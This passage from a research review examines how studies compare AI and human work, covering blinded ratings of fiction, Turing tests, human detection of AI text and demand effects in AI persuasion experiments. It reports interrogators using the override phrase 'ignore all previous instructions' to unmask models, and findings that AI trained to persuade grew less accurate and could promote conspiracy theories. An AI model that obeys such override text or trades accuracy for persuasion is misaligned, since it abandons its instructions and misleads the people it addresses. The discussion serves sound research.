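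This analysis cannot settle the matter. A higher detector score cut a passage's odds of winning on style by a factor of 6.3, which nearly matches the trained readers' preference for human passages over prompted ones (1 ÷ 0.16, or 6.25). This is probably because the detector flagged nearly all of the prompted passages and none of the human ones, so its score did little more than identify the AI passages. If so, the 16.4% means that clichés and similar features explain about a sixth of the preference for human writing. The rest could come from unmeasured faults, such as a poor grasp of the author's voice, or from trained readers recognising AI. Under either account, clichés have little left to explain once the detector flags hardly any of the passages.

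The general readers are more informative because they did not mark down passages that the detector could recognise, so fine-tuning had no such penalty to remove. With the fine-tuned passages, their choices still moved towards the AI by 29 percentage points on style and 13 on quality, and most of that shift must reflect passages that they found better. The trained readers moved further, by 45 and 31 points. The extra 16 to 18 points could mean that fine-tuning removed a penalty for recognisable AI writing, or that trained readers are more sensitive to the same improvements. The comparison is rough because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from ChatGPT alone and covered 30.

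GPT-4 did about 7 points worse with true labels in Haverals and Martin's experiment. If trained readers had recognised every prompted passage and reacted as those participants did, perfect blinding would have raised the AI's share for quality from 27% to about 34%, still a clear loss. Recognition could explain the whole result only if trained writers penalise AI several times as heavily as the public does. They might, given what they have at stake, but that would need separate evidence.

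The trained readers' agreement also suggests that they were judging more than the source. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the AI was better hidden, the trained readers' kappa fell from 0.58 to 0.54 on style and rose from 0.41 to 0.67 on quality. It should have fallen sharply if they had agreed only because they could all spot the AI. The general readers hardly agreed about quality, whether the AI was less well hidden (0.08) or better hidden (0.12).

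Fine-tuning probably removed real faults, but it may also have removed a penalty, of unknown size, that trained readers gave to prose they recognised as AI. Asking them to guess the source of each passage would show whether they recognised the prompted AI's writing, but not whether recognition changed their verdicts.

Labels would be a better test. Researchers could show trained readers the same prompted passages with true labels, with swapped labels and with none. If the penalty explanation is right, crediting the AI's passages to an MFA graduate should remove much of their disadvantage, and a true label should make little difference to readers who had already identified the AI. If the passages are simply worse, readers should still prefer the human ones under any label. Some trained readers may not believe a false label on prose that looks like ChatGPT's, so researchers would also need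 to make some human passages look more like AI writing. They could do this by adding a harmless feature that people associate with AI, such as long dashes. Readers who then liked those passages less would be reacting to the apparent source. Cutting the clichés from the prompted AI's passages would be less useful, because both explanations predict that readers would like the result better.

### Public quizzes and the problem of plot

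Newspapers and websites often ask readers to guess which passages an AI wrote. The novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran such a quiz, in which readers rated eight stories of about 350 words each and guessed which were by AI. Their guesses were no better than chance. They rated the AI stories higher on average, and the top-rated story was by an AI. One of the participating authors got four of five guesses wrong and named two AI stories as the best. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* concluded that people are "collectively awful at identifying AI writing".

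Lawrence warned that the quiz was not scientifically rigorous, and the headline goes too far. Readers were not guessing at random. Sizeable majorities correctly attributed Lawrence's own story to a human but wrongly attributed another novelist's story to AI. Right and wrong answers happened to cancel out, and a different eight stories might have given a very different score.

A quiz like this can show that particular AI passages fool many people and reveal which cues mislead them. It cannot measure how often people detect AI fiction in general, because somebody chose the passages and the readers volunteered. Its quality ratings are also not a clean measure of the output effect, since people are looking for AI as they read.

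Very short texts also leave out most of what a writer does in a story. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their writers and models detailed instructions about content, which left both little room to construct a plot. They quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice predictable and says that "great plots aren't predictable". Even in stories of about five sentences, models have fallen short of ordinary people on novelty and surprise while writing more complex sentences. To blind readers of longer fiction, a researcher can cut stock phrases or fine-tune the model until an AI detector no longer flags its text, but a reader who knows how AI stories tend to unfold may still recognise one. Rewriting the plot to hide its source would change what readers are supposed to judge.

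## Telling AI from human: the Turing test and practised readers

The result of a Turing test is the judge's guess about which participant is human. Researchers who compare the quality of AI and human work use such guesses only to check the blinding, if they collect them at all. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to pass as the human, and the interrogator decides which one is.

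Jones and Bergen report that some AI models now pass the Turing test, first in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and then in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). But other researchers have found readers who recognise AI articles almost without error. The two findings are compatible because the judges had different experience and the AI had different instructions.

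### One interrogator and two witnesses

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to talk to the human witness and an AI witness at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. The conversations in the 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

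The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators picked it as the human 23% of the time. If they had been guessing at random, they would have picked it about half the time, and a tie between a person and a modern model would have meant little. The result shows that they could spot a crude program, but not that they would notice a subtle difference. Some who picked ELIZA did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

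In a later replication, 205 people recruited through Prolific played 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used GPT-5 instead. The table gives the results of both tests, with a blinding index calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Length of game | AI witness | Prompt | How often interrogators picked the AI as the human | Blinding index |
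|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | −0.46 |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | 0.28 |
| 5 minutes | Llama 3.1 | Persona | 56% | −0.12 |
| 5 minutes | Llama 3.1 | Basic | 38% | 0.24 |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | 0.58 |
| 5 minutes | ELIZA | None | 23% | 0.54 |
| 15 minutes | GPT-5 | Persona | 59% | −0.18 |
| 15 minutes | Llama 3.1 | Persona | 56% | −0.12 |
| 15 minutes | ELIZA | None | 17% | 0.66 |

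With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so interrogators were right in 27%. The index is therefore 2 × 0.27 − 1, or −0.46. With the basic prompt, interrogators were right in 64% of games, which gives an index of 0.28. Every game paired one person with one machine, so the index is the same for the person and the machine, and a habit of answering "human" could not affect it.

### Why 73% is not a tie

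If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it in 73% of games, so, like other judges with a strongly negative index, they must have noticed a difference and attached the wrong label to it. Reversing all their verdicts would have identified the machine just as often.

Jones and Bergen address this objection by arguing that an interrogator compares each witness with a mental picture of how people and AIs behave. They add that real people also vary in how well they fit the picture, so if two people competed, one might win most of the time. This is a reasonable defence of calling the model humanlike, but it implies that interrogators could perceive a difference, and they could have reacted to it in a blind comparison of quality.

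An average near 50% can also hide differences between groups of interrogators. Llama's 56% with the persona prompt combines 65% among Prolific interrogators, which is significantly above chance, with 45% among students. The data can't show how consistent any one interrogator was, because each faced GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt only once.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Like Microsoft's standard for translation, this is easier to meet in a small test. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 42% of its 76 games against Prolific interrogators, which was not significantly below 50% but also not significantly above ELIZA's 27%. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so that result does not have this weakness.

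### How much the design matters

The persona prompt made more difference than the choice between GPT-4.5 and Llama. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt and both models after a pilot that compared five prompts and seven models. They then tested them on new participants, so luck in the pilot did not inflate the 73%. But the figure describes the best combination they found, not a typical one. In their earlier test with a single witness, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, although the 6% came from only 18 games.

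A critic could argue that the person who wrote the persona deserves part of the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would trivially fail by revealing that it is an AI. They also note that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. Both points are sound if the question is whether these systems can pass as people, but the models did not work out for themselves how to seem human, as Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*. For a blind comparison of quality, the results with the basic prompt are probably the better guide, because researchers seldom give the AI a character to play.

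GPT-4.5 achieved its 73% in brief chats, against human strangers who had no such coaching. They were ordinary participants who may not have tried hard to seem human or known how to. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They also suggest that future tests offer incentives and let interrogators practise with feedback.

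Students did better than Prolific workers. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, students identified the person in 31% of games and Prolific workers in 24%. Against Llama with the same prompt, the figures were 55% and 35%. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang or where to have lunch on campus. Students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better with almost every type of question, so their choice of questions alone does not explain their advantage.

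Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. They did best when they typed nonsense or something else strange, or tried to override the model's prompt with a message like "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen caution that skilled interrogators may have been more likely to try the unusual approaches. If the approaches themselves work, results from five minutes of small talk underestimate how well a determined interrogator could tell AI from human.

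Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object to the time limit. They ran 37 games without one, each with an interrogator, a human witness and GPT-4-Turbo. Interrogators took about 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 games, a blinding index of 0.95. Temtsin and colleagues also object to 50% as the standard, because Turing proposed comparing the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. When they ran the game with a man pretending to be a woman, interrogators were right in 16 of 37 cases. This is not significantly different from 50%, so the choice of standard made little difference.

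Game length is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two teams' results, since it had no significant effect on accuracy within Temtsin and colleagues' games. Temtsin's team also used an older model and told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. In the replication, Llama played Prolific interrogators with the persona prompt and won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute ones. That drop could be chance. If it is real, the extra time made interrogators more accurate, but they were still wrong in more than half of the longer games.

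Judges who ask the questions themselves may not do much better than those who only read the transcript. In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), 50 students read transcripts of conversations between an interrogator and a single witness. The readers were right 60% of the time and the original interrogators 64%, but the difference was not significant. The readers judged GPT-4o to be human in 30% of its transcripts when it had a minimal prompt. When its prompt told it to write informally and make spelling mistakes, they judged it to be human in 84%, compared with 73% for real people.

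### Readers who write with ChatGPT

Articles written without a persona are much easier to recognise, at least for some readers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, they had an AI write an article with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers saw the 300 articles in five batches of 60, half of them human-written, and labelled each as human or AI without any training or feedback.

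The team began with five freelancers. Four rarely or never used language models for writing. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also attributed about 52% of the human ones to AI, which gives blinding indices of 0.13 for the AI articles and −0.04 for the human ones. Both are close to guessing, although these readers' average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth freelancer, who edited AI text daily, was almost perfect. The team then recruited four more people with a background similar to the fifth's, and all four did well on the same batch. Together, the five practised readers recognised 93% of its AI articles and mistook 3% of its human ones for AI, giving indices of 0.85 and 0.93.

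The table shows how these five readers did across all the batches. The percentages are averages of their individual results, and the last column gives the number of mistakes when at least three of the five had to agree.

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles recognised | Human articles mistaken for AI | Majority's mistakes (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 |
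| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 1 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known tells | 74% | 7% | 0 |

The majority verdict of the five readers was wrong about one article in 300. For a blind study, the individual results matter more because judges usually rate alone. Individual accuracy fell on articles by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, mostly because one reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This reader recognised as AI 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those designed to avoid telltale signs. The other four readers averaged 95% and 92.5% on the same two sets.

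Paraphrasing did not help hide the source. In their correct explanations, the readers mentioned typical AI vocabulary more often for paraphrased articles (88%) than for GPT-4o's original ones (70%), so the rewriting may have added clues. For the last batch, the team paid the readers to list the clues they used, compiled these into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. The resulting articles still had giveaways, such as more frequent use of "Dr." or "Prof." than in human writing.

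Over half of the practised readers' explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as the words "crucial" and "testament". These readers also noticed formulaic sentences, lists of exactly three items, faultless grammar, a lack of surprise and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. The unpractised readers looked at some of the same features but misread them. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought that people write more grammatically than machines. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude featured someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five practised readers noticed that AI reused certain names.

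The title's claim about frequent ChatGPT users is broader than the evidence, which comes from five freelancers. The team chose four of them because they resembled the first, who had done well. Those four also did well, which is still hard to attribute to luck. But the team did not separate experience with AI from general editing skill. The articles were also professionally edited journalism, so the result may not carry over to informal writing.

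Neither Jones and Bergen nor Rathi and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more were better at recognising them. This does not necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues, because people who ask a chatbot questions have less reason to study its prose than people who edit that prose for a living. The messages from Jones and Bergen's witnesses were also at most 300 characters long, too short to show most of the patterns that the practised readers described, and the persona hid others.

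Brief training may not replace this experience. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research in which training raised people's accuracy in telling text by GPT-3, an early model, from human writing to only about 55%.

### Detection studies from 2026

Most studies published in 2026 selected participants for something other than their experience with AI prose. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news items, found no significant difference between how human the machine-written and human-written items seemed, and concluded that people cannot tell them apart. But about 98% of the items were machine-written, which would leave only around 46 judgments of human news if people saw the items in that proportion. The models were also old, and the newest was GPT-4o. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants who each judged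 at least five items would have produced more than 5,000 judgments.

Loth and colleagues also found that people who said they were familiar with fake news identified the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). This might reflect skill, but with so few human items, anyone who is generally suspicious and answers "machine" will usually be right.

In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly identified the origin of 44.6% of true AI-written news items and 58.6% of fake ones. They may have reasoned that a believable story must come from a person, much as poetry readers seem to have assumed that a poem they enjoyed was human work.

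Knowing the subject does not reliably help either. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists a study in which 45 mental health clinicians could not tell an AI's advice from an expert's. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. The urologists in *Confidence without consensus?* were right about half the time, and twenty ear, nose and throat clinicians in a similar study were right 44.7% of the time. By contrast, the three experienced surgeons in *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* mistook AI-written reviews for human work in only 26.7% of cases, though they judged very few texts.

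None of these studies tested practised readers on the newest models, so it is uncertain whether such readers would still succeed, although the newest models' writing still has tells. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models single texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were 94–95% accurate on more than 36,000 documents. Accuracy on new stories, which the models could not have seen in training, was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. Opus 5.5 could also name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

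A machine may detect patterns too faint for a person to notice, so its success does not prove that practised readers can keep up. These readers still recognised AI text when the model came from a different company and, with one exception, when o1-pro replaced GPT-4o. They would probably still recognise much of the unedited prose of a model they use every day. They are likely to struggle more with text from a model fine-tuned on one author's books. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, detection software almost never flagged such passages.

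### Whose ignorance blinding relies on

Removing names hides the source only from judges who do not know what AI writing looks like. The evaluators in Hannover recognised GPT-3.5's medical answers almost every time, while general readers who had to tell the same model's poems from those of famous poets were right only 46.6% of the time. The tasks differed, but Russell and colleagues found a similar contrast between two groups who read the same 60 articles.

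If judges treat a guess like a label, unblinding reduces the AI's lead by roughly the label effect multiplied by the average of the two blinding indices. Ruben and colleagues found a label effect of 0.30 points for the empathy of medical answers. If a study of articles had the same label effect, the AI would lose about 0.01 points with Russell's unpractised readers as judges, whose average index is about 0.05. With the practised readers, whose average index is 0.89, it would lose 0.27 points on identical texts. Judges who were wrong about the source as often as the interrogators were about GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt would instead add about 0.14 points to the AI's score.

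Researchers could recruit judges who never write with AI, but such judges become harder to find as more professionals use it, and those who avoid it may hold unusual views about it. Readers can also suspect AI when nobody has mentioned it. Among 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books, Dibia found that 4.4% raised the possibility of AI authorship unprompted. Some cited concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow writing, so suspicion does not always mean that the reader detected signs of AI.

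A judge who has no practice at recognising AI writing can paste the text into a chatbot instead. This would have worked poorly in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 55% on a smaller sample of Desai and colleagues' documents, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% on the same sample. A model can also identify human writers, as Fable 5.2 did for 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. A blinded study in 2026 therefore depends on its judges being unable to recognise AI writing and not asking a model that can.

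## Persuasion experiments and demand effects

In a persuasion experiment, participants state an opinion, are given an argument from an AI or a person, and state their opinion again. The researcher measures the change. Because nobody has to rate the AI's work, this design avoids some problems of blind ratings, such as a judge's taste for a certain style, but it makes demand effects harder to avoid. Someone who has rated a belief at 80 out of 100, read several hundred words against it and then been asked the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see. They may lower the number to be polite or to seem open-minded, or keep it at 80 to show that they don't give in easily.

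If the average rating falls by 15 points, part of the fall may be real persuasion, part a demand effect, and part drift, because people who start with an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time. Researchers have three main ways to separate these causes.

Researchers can measure the drift with a control conversation, in which other participants chat with the same AI about an unrelated topic, and then subtract it. This does not remove the demand effect, because a control conversation about pets, for example, does not pressure participants to revise a belief about the moon landings.

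In a delayed follow-up, researchers ask the question again weeks later, when any wish to be polite to the chatbot should have worn off. But participants are still answering the same researchers, and they may remember their last answer and want to be consistent. Those who return may also differ from those who drop out.

A behavioural outcome records what people do, such as donating money or sharing a post, which is usually harder to fake than a rating on a scale. But participants still know they are being observed, and many studies ask only what people intend to do.

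### Debates against GPT-4 or a person

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

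When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time. Without the information, the odds were 22% higher, which could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues first reported that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with the information than without it, but they withdrew this claim in a 2026 *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error (the corrected P value is 0.07). The study therefore doesn't establish that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

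Everyone went through the same procedure, so any pressure to change an answer should have been about the same against either opponent if participants could not tell whether they faced GPT-4 or a person. But when asked afterwards, participants correctly identified GPT-4 in about three quarters of its debates (a blinding index of roughly 0.5). In debates between people, they were right 52% of the time (an index of 0.04).

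Participants who thought they had debated an AI also moved further towards their opponent's side, with 37% higher odds of greater agreement. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede to a machine, or may assume that arguments they found good came from a machine. A demand effect is also possible, since someone who believes the opponent is an AI may conclude that the study is about AI persuasion and report being persuaded. The data cannot distinguish between these three explanations.

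None of them accounts for much of GPT-4's advantage. Participants believed they were facing an AI in about 75% of the AI debates and 48% of the human ones. If that belief raises the odds of agreement by 37%, a 27-point gap in belief would raise them by about 9%, far less than the 81% the team found. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for belief, the figure fell to 70%. The adjustment is imperfect because participants reported their belief after the debate, when being persuaded could already have influenced it.

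In every debate condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side the researchers had told them to argue. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from keeping people from talking themselves into their assigned position.

The human comparator was fairly weak because the opponents were paid participants who had three or four minutes for each stage, and some were defending views they didn't hold. The team also discarded 20 debates because a participant seemed to have used AI or copied text, so researchers need to check for AI use on the human side of such experiments too. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a stronger comparator in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They tested political messages by GPT-4 and by persuasion experts on 4,955 people, and GPT-4 roughly matched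 the experts.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used both a control conversation and a delayed follow-up. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, knowing that it was an AI. With some participants, it argued against the theory, addressing the evidence they had given. With the control group, it discussed American healthcare, cats and dogs, or firefighters.

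| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after the AI argued against the theory | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief after a control conversation | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between the groups, in points out of 100 | 16.8 | 12.3 |

In the first study, the team asked participants about their belief again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

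These are the original figures, and the paper has since needed correcting. According to Phelan's summary of the *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, posted in September 2026, contain 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The abstract posted with them still reports a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The finding looks sound, but the effect sizes in the table may change slightly.

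The control conversations show that drift was small, but they don't rule out a demand effect, because only the treatment group spent eight minutes with an AI that was plainly trying to change their answers. The two-month follow-up makes politeness an unlikely explanation, but participants may still have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

Costello and colleagues also looked for effects beyond the belief under discussion. In the first study, average belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points. Participants may have become more sceptical in general, or they may have decided that the researchers disapproved of conspiracy theories and lowered their ratings to match. In the second study, people became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with its supporters. These were stated intentions, which participants can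 adjust as easily as a belief rating. Intentions to join a protest did not change significantly, though few people had planned to join one beforehand.

Later experiments address demand effects more directly. In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers tested eight versions of the procedure on 1,297 people. Belief still fell when participants were told that the AI aimed to change their minds. It did not fall when the AI tried to persuade them without counterevidence. People in that version could presumably tell that the AI was trying to persuade them, so if a wish to please had caused the fall in belief, belief should have fallen there too.

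Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. One comparison group had a control conversation, and another read only a statement that their claim was incorrect. The statement reveals the answer the researchers favour without giving any reason for it. Conversations in which the AI fact-checked the claim reduced confidence in it more than the statement did.

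Both results count against the idea that participants merely went along with the AI. They do not rule out a subtler demand effect, in which people feel obliged to concede to a good argument but not to a bare assertion. Participants would then report a change of mind they had not really had, but only when the evidence was strong.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Among 3,996 Americans, belief moved substantially in whichever direction the AI argued. We would also expect that shift if participants were trying to oblige. But when the team told the model to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories became far less effective, which suggests that the strength of the case mattered and not just the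 direction of the pressure.

Participants in this experiment also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a theory greatly improved the posts, while arguments for one had little effect, although both kinds had changed the ratings. Some of the increase in stated belief may have been superficial, or people may be reluctant to endorse a conspiracy theory in public even when they find it more plausible than before. The posts are only a partial substitute for real behaviour, since participants' friends would not see them.

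### Calling the AI a person

If people concede out of politeness, they might concede more readily to a person than to a machine. Two teams tested this by varying what they told participants about an AI that argued against the participants' beliefs, and got conflicting results.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told 955 people that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points overall, and the label made no significant difference. But the word "expert" does not necessarily mean a person. In their final comments, 45% of the expert group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%),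 but the conclusion held when the team assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a large label effect. The participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and discussed a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew it was an AI. The team told others they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when the chatbot was labelled as an AI and by 12.9 when it was labelled as a human, and rose by 0.8 in the control group.

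Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would work better, but the human label did. However, they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group, and had no equivalent test for the AI-label group. People who saw through the deception may also have been harder to persuade. If those 87 had been included and had not changed their minds at all, the average fall under the human label would have been about 8.8 points, and its lead over the AI label would have shrunk from 5.9 points to 1.7.

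A real label effect remains plausible, since the fallacious comments in *Label Over Logic?* also seemed more logical under a human label. The effect need not come from politeness, because Ballot's participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received a message portraying a chatbot as biased were less likely to call it persuasive, although the message may also have hinted at how they should respond.

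### Comparing many models

Demand effects matter less when researchers compare one AI with another. If every participant faces an AI that is trying to persuade them, the pressure to change an answer is roughly equal in every group, so it largely cancels out when the groups are compared.

Hackenburg led two experiments of this kind in 2025. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, people read messages of about 200 words on American political issues, written by 24 language models of very different sizes. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly, and the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones.

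In the other experiment, about 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and choosing a better prompt increased it by up to 27%. Personalisation and model size mattered less. The team checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

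These rankings are more secure than the size of the overall effect, which depends on a comparison with people whom no AI had tried to persuade. Demand effects could still influence the rankings, because more forceful arguments make the persuasive aim more obvious. When the team contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Either a fading demand effect or ordinary forgetting could explain part of the loss. Costello's participants showed no such decline over two months, perhaps because they had received detailed answers to their own evidence on a question of fact.

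### Measuring the demand effect

Researchers can test for demand effects by revealing the hypothesis to some participants and seeing what changes. The political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson did this in 2019 with online versions of five existing survey experiments. Tabach reports that the experiments had more than 12,000 participants in total and that telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. Even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect.

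In 2018, the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed a method for estimating how large the demand effect could be. Researchers openly ask some participants for a higher answer and others for a lower one. If these requests are at least as strong as any hidden pressure in the study, the answer people would give under no pressure must lie between the two groups' answers.

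Suppose a chatbot argues against the claim that a water company covered up a leak. These are invented averages for belief in the claim afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Conversation | Researchers ask for higher belief | No request | Researchers ask for lower belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 73 | 70 | 67 |
| Chatbot argues against the claim | 61 | 57 | 55 |

Without any request, the chatbot appears to lower belief by 13 points (70 − 57). To find the smallest effect it could have had after allowing for demand, the researcher subtracts the highest figure for the chatbot's argument from the lowest for the unrelated conversation, which gives 6 points (67 − 61). The opposite combination gives the largest effect, 18 points (73 − 55). The chatbot therefore persuaded people by between 6 and 18 points, so demand cannot explain the whole result. If the requests had moved every average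 by 8 points in each direction, the lower limit would have been −3 (62 − 65), and demand could have explained the entire effect.

In de Quidt and colleagues' tests of 11 standard economics tasks, mild requests in opposite directions moved answers apart by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The original effects in Costello's two studies were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. If demand in those conversations was about as strong as a mild request, it could explain only a small part of those effects.

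Results from ordinary survey experiments may not carry over to debates with a chatbot. Participants in those experiments usually read a short text and answer some questions. No partner replies to their objections, and the purpose is often obscure, so revealing it gives them new information. In a debate with a chatbot, the purpose is obvious from the start. Telling participants that the AI is meant to change their minds may therefore make no difference, which weakens what we can conclude from the part of *Just the facts* that did this. Another limitation is that participants were told the AI's aim, which is not quite the same as the researchers' hypothesis.

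Asking for answers in both directions is more informative. Participants who are told that the researchers expect them to keep their original belief have a reason to resist the pressure from the conversation. If their ratings still fall nearly as far as everyone else's, demand is probably a small part of the effect. But this method gives valid limits only if the request outweighs the hidden pressure, and one sentence of instructions may be too weak after eight minutes of argument. Some people may also do the opposite of what the researchers ask. Persuasion studies using this method should therefore repeat the request just before the final question and test requests of different strengths.

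### When the AI does nothing

Expectations can also distort tests of AI tools. Researchers study this with placebos, telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and had them click targets as quickly and accurately as they could. Each student did this three times, in varying order: once with no claim of AI help, once with "predictive AI" that supposedly corrected their movements, and once with an AI that supposedly read their heart rate and perspiration through a sensor.

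| | No AI | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

The students expected to do much better with AI, but their performance hardly changed. Their ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably either. In interviews, though, many said the mouse had felt "smoother" or "faster" with the predictive AI, and none suspected deception.

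The rise in expectations may be partly a demand effect. The experimenter read out a technical description of the AI's help, and the students then had to predict how they would perform compared with the other settings. Predicting no improvement would have been odd after that introduction. The students had a similar reason to mention a benefit in the interviews. Clicking speed is harder to adjust out of politeness, so the objective measure is the most convincing part of the study, though with only 28 people it could still have missed a small effect.

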